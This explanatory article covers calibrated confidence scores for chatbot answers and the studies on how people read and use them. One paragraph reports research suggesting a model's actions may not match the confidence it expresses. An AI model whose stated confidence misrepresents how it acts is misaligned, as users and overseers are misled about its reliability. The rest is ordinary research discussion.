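If both sides are conversation-calibrated, they soon agree in most cases, by the same argument that shows patching must end. Replacing the doctor's 0.6 with the model's calibrated 0.8 lowers the average squared error by 0.2² = 0.04. If the two sides still disagree by at least ε in a share δ of all cases, each round lowers the overall error by at least δε², so they can disagree this much for at most 1/(δε²) rounds. When they agree, their final number is more accurate on average than either side's first number.

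With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, far longer than any real conversation. Collina and colleagues also study a version where each side names only the action it prefers, such as giving a treatment or withholding it. In that version, ε measures a difference in benefit instead of probability, and the limit is 1/(δε), or 100 rounds for the same values.

The harder assumption to meet is that the user is conversation-calibrated too. Collina and colleagues give an algorithm that can make any model conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to, but no algorithm can do this for a person. If only the model meets the condition, its reply is still at least as accurate on average as the user's last number, by the same calculation, but the user's next number could undo any improvement. The model also has to learn the outcome after each conversation, which a chatbot often can't.

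### The number and the words around it

A reply might say "It's definitely Canberra" beside a corrected score of 0.65. The guarantee covers only the score. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against presenting confident language as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for the specific task and product. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raises the concern that a model's actions may not match the confidence it expresses, so a low score beside an answer doesn't mean that the model will act cautiously when asked to carry out a task.

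The wording of an answer can still influence how much people trust it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments with 301 participants in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A user might therefore find a long, fluent reply more convincing than the modest confidence score next to it.

One remedy is to choose wording that fits the score. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested this by selecting explanations to match the model's confidence. For all three models, this brought people's confidence closer to the model's accuracy and helped them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A developer could use the corrected score to select the explanation.

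Letting the model choose its own words for the score is riskier. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models rank probability phrases in much the same order as people do but assign them higher probabilities. A model might therefore express 70% with a phrase that people take to mean a lower probability. A fixed list of phrases, based on how people read them, would avoid this.

A reply's wording can also contain information that the score lacks. Answers with a hedge such as "I'm not certain about the date" may be less accurate than others with the same score. The developer can treat hedged replies as a group, as Fedorova and colleagues did with expressions of uncertainty in the model's reasoning. The score then already reflects the hedge, so a user shouldn't discount the answer again because of it.

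### Whether a user can raise the score by rephrasing

In the table of decisions, the score is 0.65 for a follow-up turn with a suggestion and 0.95 for a first message without one. A user could therefore get a much higher score by starting a new chat and asking the question neutrally. The higher score may be justified, because the model may give a different answer once the suggestion is gone, and answers to neutral questions are right more often in this example.

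If a user rewords a question and gets the same answer with a different score, the higher score isn't necessarily the better estimate. Keeping the highest of several scores tends to overstate the chance that the answer is right, even if each score is calibrated on its own. Suppose two wordings each produce a score of 0.8 half the time and 0.4 otherwise, independently of each other, and that both scores are calibrated. Suppose also that the answer is right every time when both scores are 0.8, 60% of the time when they differ, and 20% of the time when both are 0.4. A user who keeps the higher score will see 0.8 in three-quarters of cases, but only 73% of those answers will be right.

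A developer can partly correct this by making "the user has asked this before" a group, though software may not detect a repeated question if the user opens a new chat. The developer would also need to refit the correction if users learned which phrases raise the score.

Proposing alternatives and asking for a score each time has a different weakness, which is that the model can give high scores to answers that conflict. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) added up GPT-4.1's confidence in its own answer and in ten alternatives it had generated. The total was higher for questions the model had answered wrongly, which fits the idea that models are more suggestible when they are unsure. A user who gets 80% for Sydney and 70% for Canberra should treat these scores as a warning, since they add up to 150% and at most one of the answers can be right.

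### How people read the number

Even a perfect confidence score can help only if people understand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they interpreted a confidence percentage in conflicting ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from a source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between interpretations during the interview.

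The researchers then showed 5,151 people a single chatbot reply about gardening, mathematics or medicine. On average, participants who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the reply's accuracy 3.77 out of 5, and those who saw a low-confidence indicator rated it 3.62. Some indicators were percentages (85% for high and 30% for low), and there was no sign that the format changed the effect. But participants had little reason to rely on the indicator, because it was unrelated to whether the reply was correct and they saw only one reply. When they learned whether the reply was correct, their trust fell most if it had been confident and wrong.

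Showing people numerical scores has also had disappointing effects on their decisions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. Those who saw one uncertainty score for the whole reply answered 61.7% correctly, compared with 65.7% for those who saw none, but the difference was not statistically significant. The score made people slightly less confident in their own answers. The score was the model's own estimate, which the researchers deliberately left uncorrected, so this is evidence against showing raw scores rather than calibrated ones.

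In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibration affects people's trust in predictions and the decisions they make with them. In one experiment, 150 people used rain forecasts to decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity, and in another, 175 people used repayment predictions to decide whether to approve loans. Isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Neither people's trust nor the correlation between predictions and decisions changed noticeably.

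Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the calibrated numbers for how people tend to perceive probabilities. In prospect theory, a standard account of decisions under risk, people give a probability p the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.71, the value the researchers used for Americans, people weight a displayed 90% as if it were about 79%, and a displayed 10% as if it were about 17%. The adjusted system therefore shows a more extreme number than the true one. In both experiments, this adjustment made decisions follow the predictions significantly more closely than calibration alone did, but the researchers didn't measure whether people made better decisions. The adjustment also breaks calibration, so anyone who takes a displayed 90% literally will be overconfident.

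The best evidence for numerical confidence scores comes from people who receive feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge from an AI's confidence alone whether it was right, and told them after each of 50 attempts whether it had been. With an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten attempts to 87% in the last ten, and it rose by a similar amount with an underconfident AI. When the AI was less accurate at higher confidence, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern, compared with under 15% in the other conditions.

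Li and Steyvers modelled this learning with a straight line in log-odds, the same formula as Platt scaling, so people were in effect recalibrating the scores in their heads. This suggests that ordinary overconfidence may do less harm to regular users than its size implies. Multicalibration is still useful, because a single mental correction can't fix opposite errors in different groups. Users would have to notice the difference and learn a separate rule for each kind of message. Users who have learned to discount an overconfident chatbot may also keep discounting its scores for a while after the developer corrects them.

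Chatbot users seldom get feedback this quickly, and the scores in the experiment made right and wrong answers unusually easy to tell apart. Results from other studies are mixed. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and its effect depended on the quality of the explanation. The paper also cites earlier medical research in which confidence scores improved diagnosis.

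Numbers seem most useful to people who repeatedly face the same kind of decision and learn how each one turned out. A casual user needs at least an explanation of what the number means, as Warren and colleagues recommend. The explanation for a multicalibrated score of 0.65 could read: "About 65 in 100 answers with this score are right, including when users suggest an answer. We have not checked this one."
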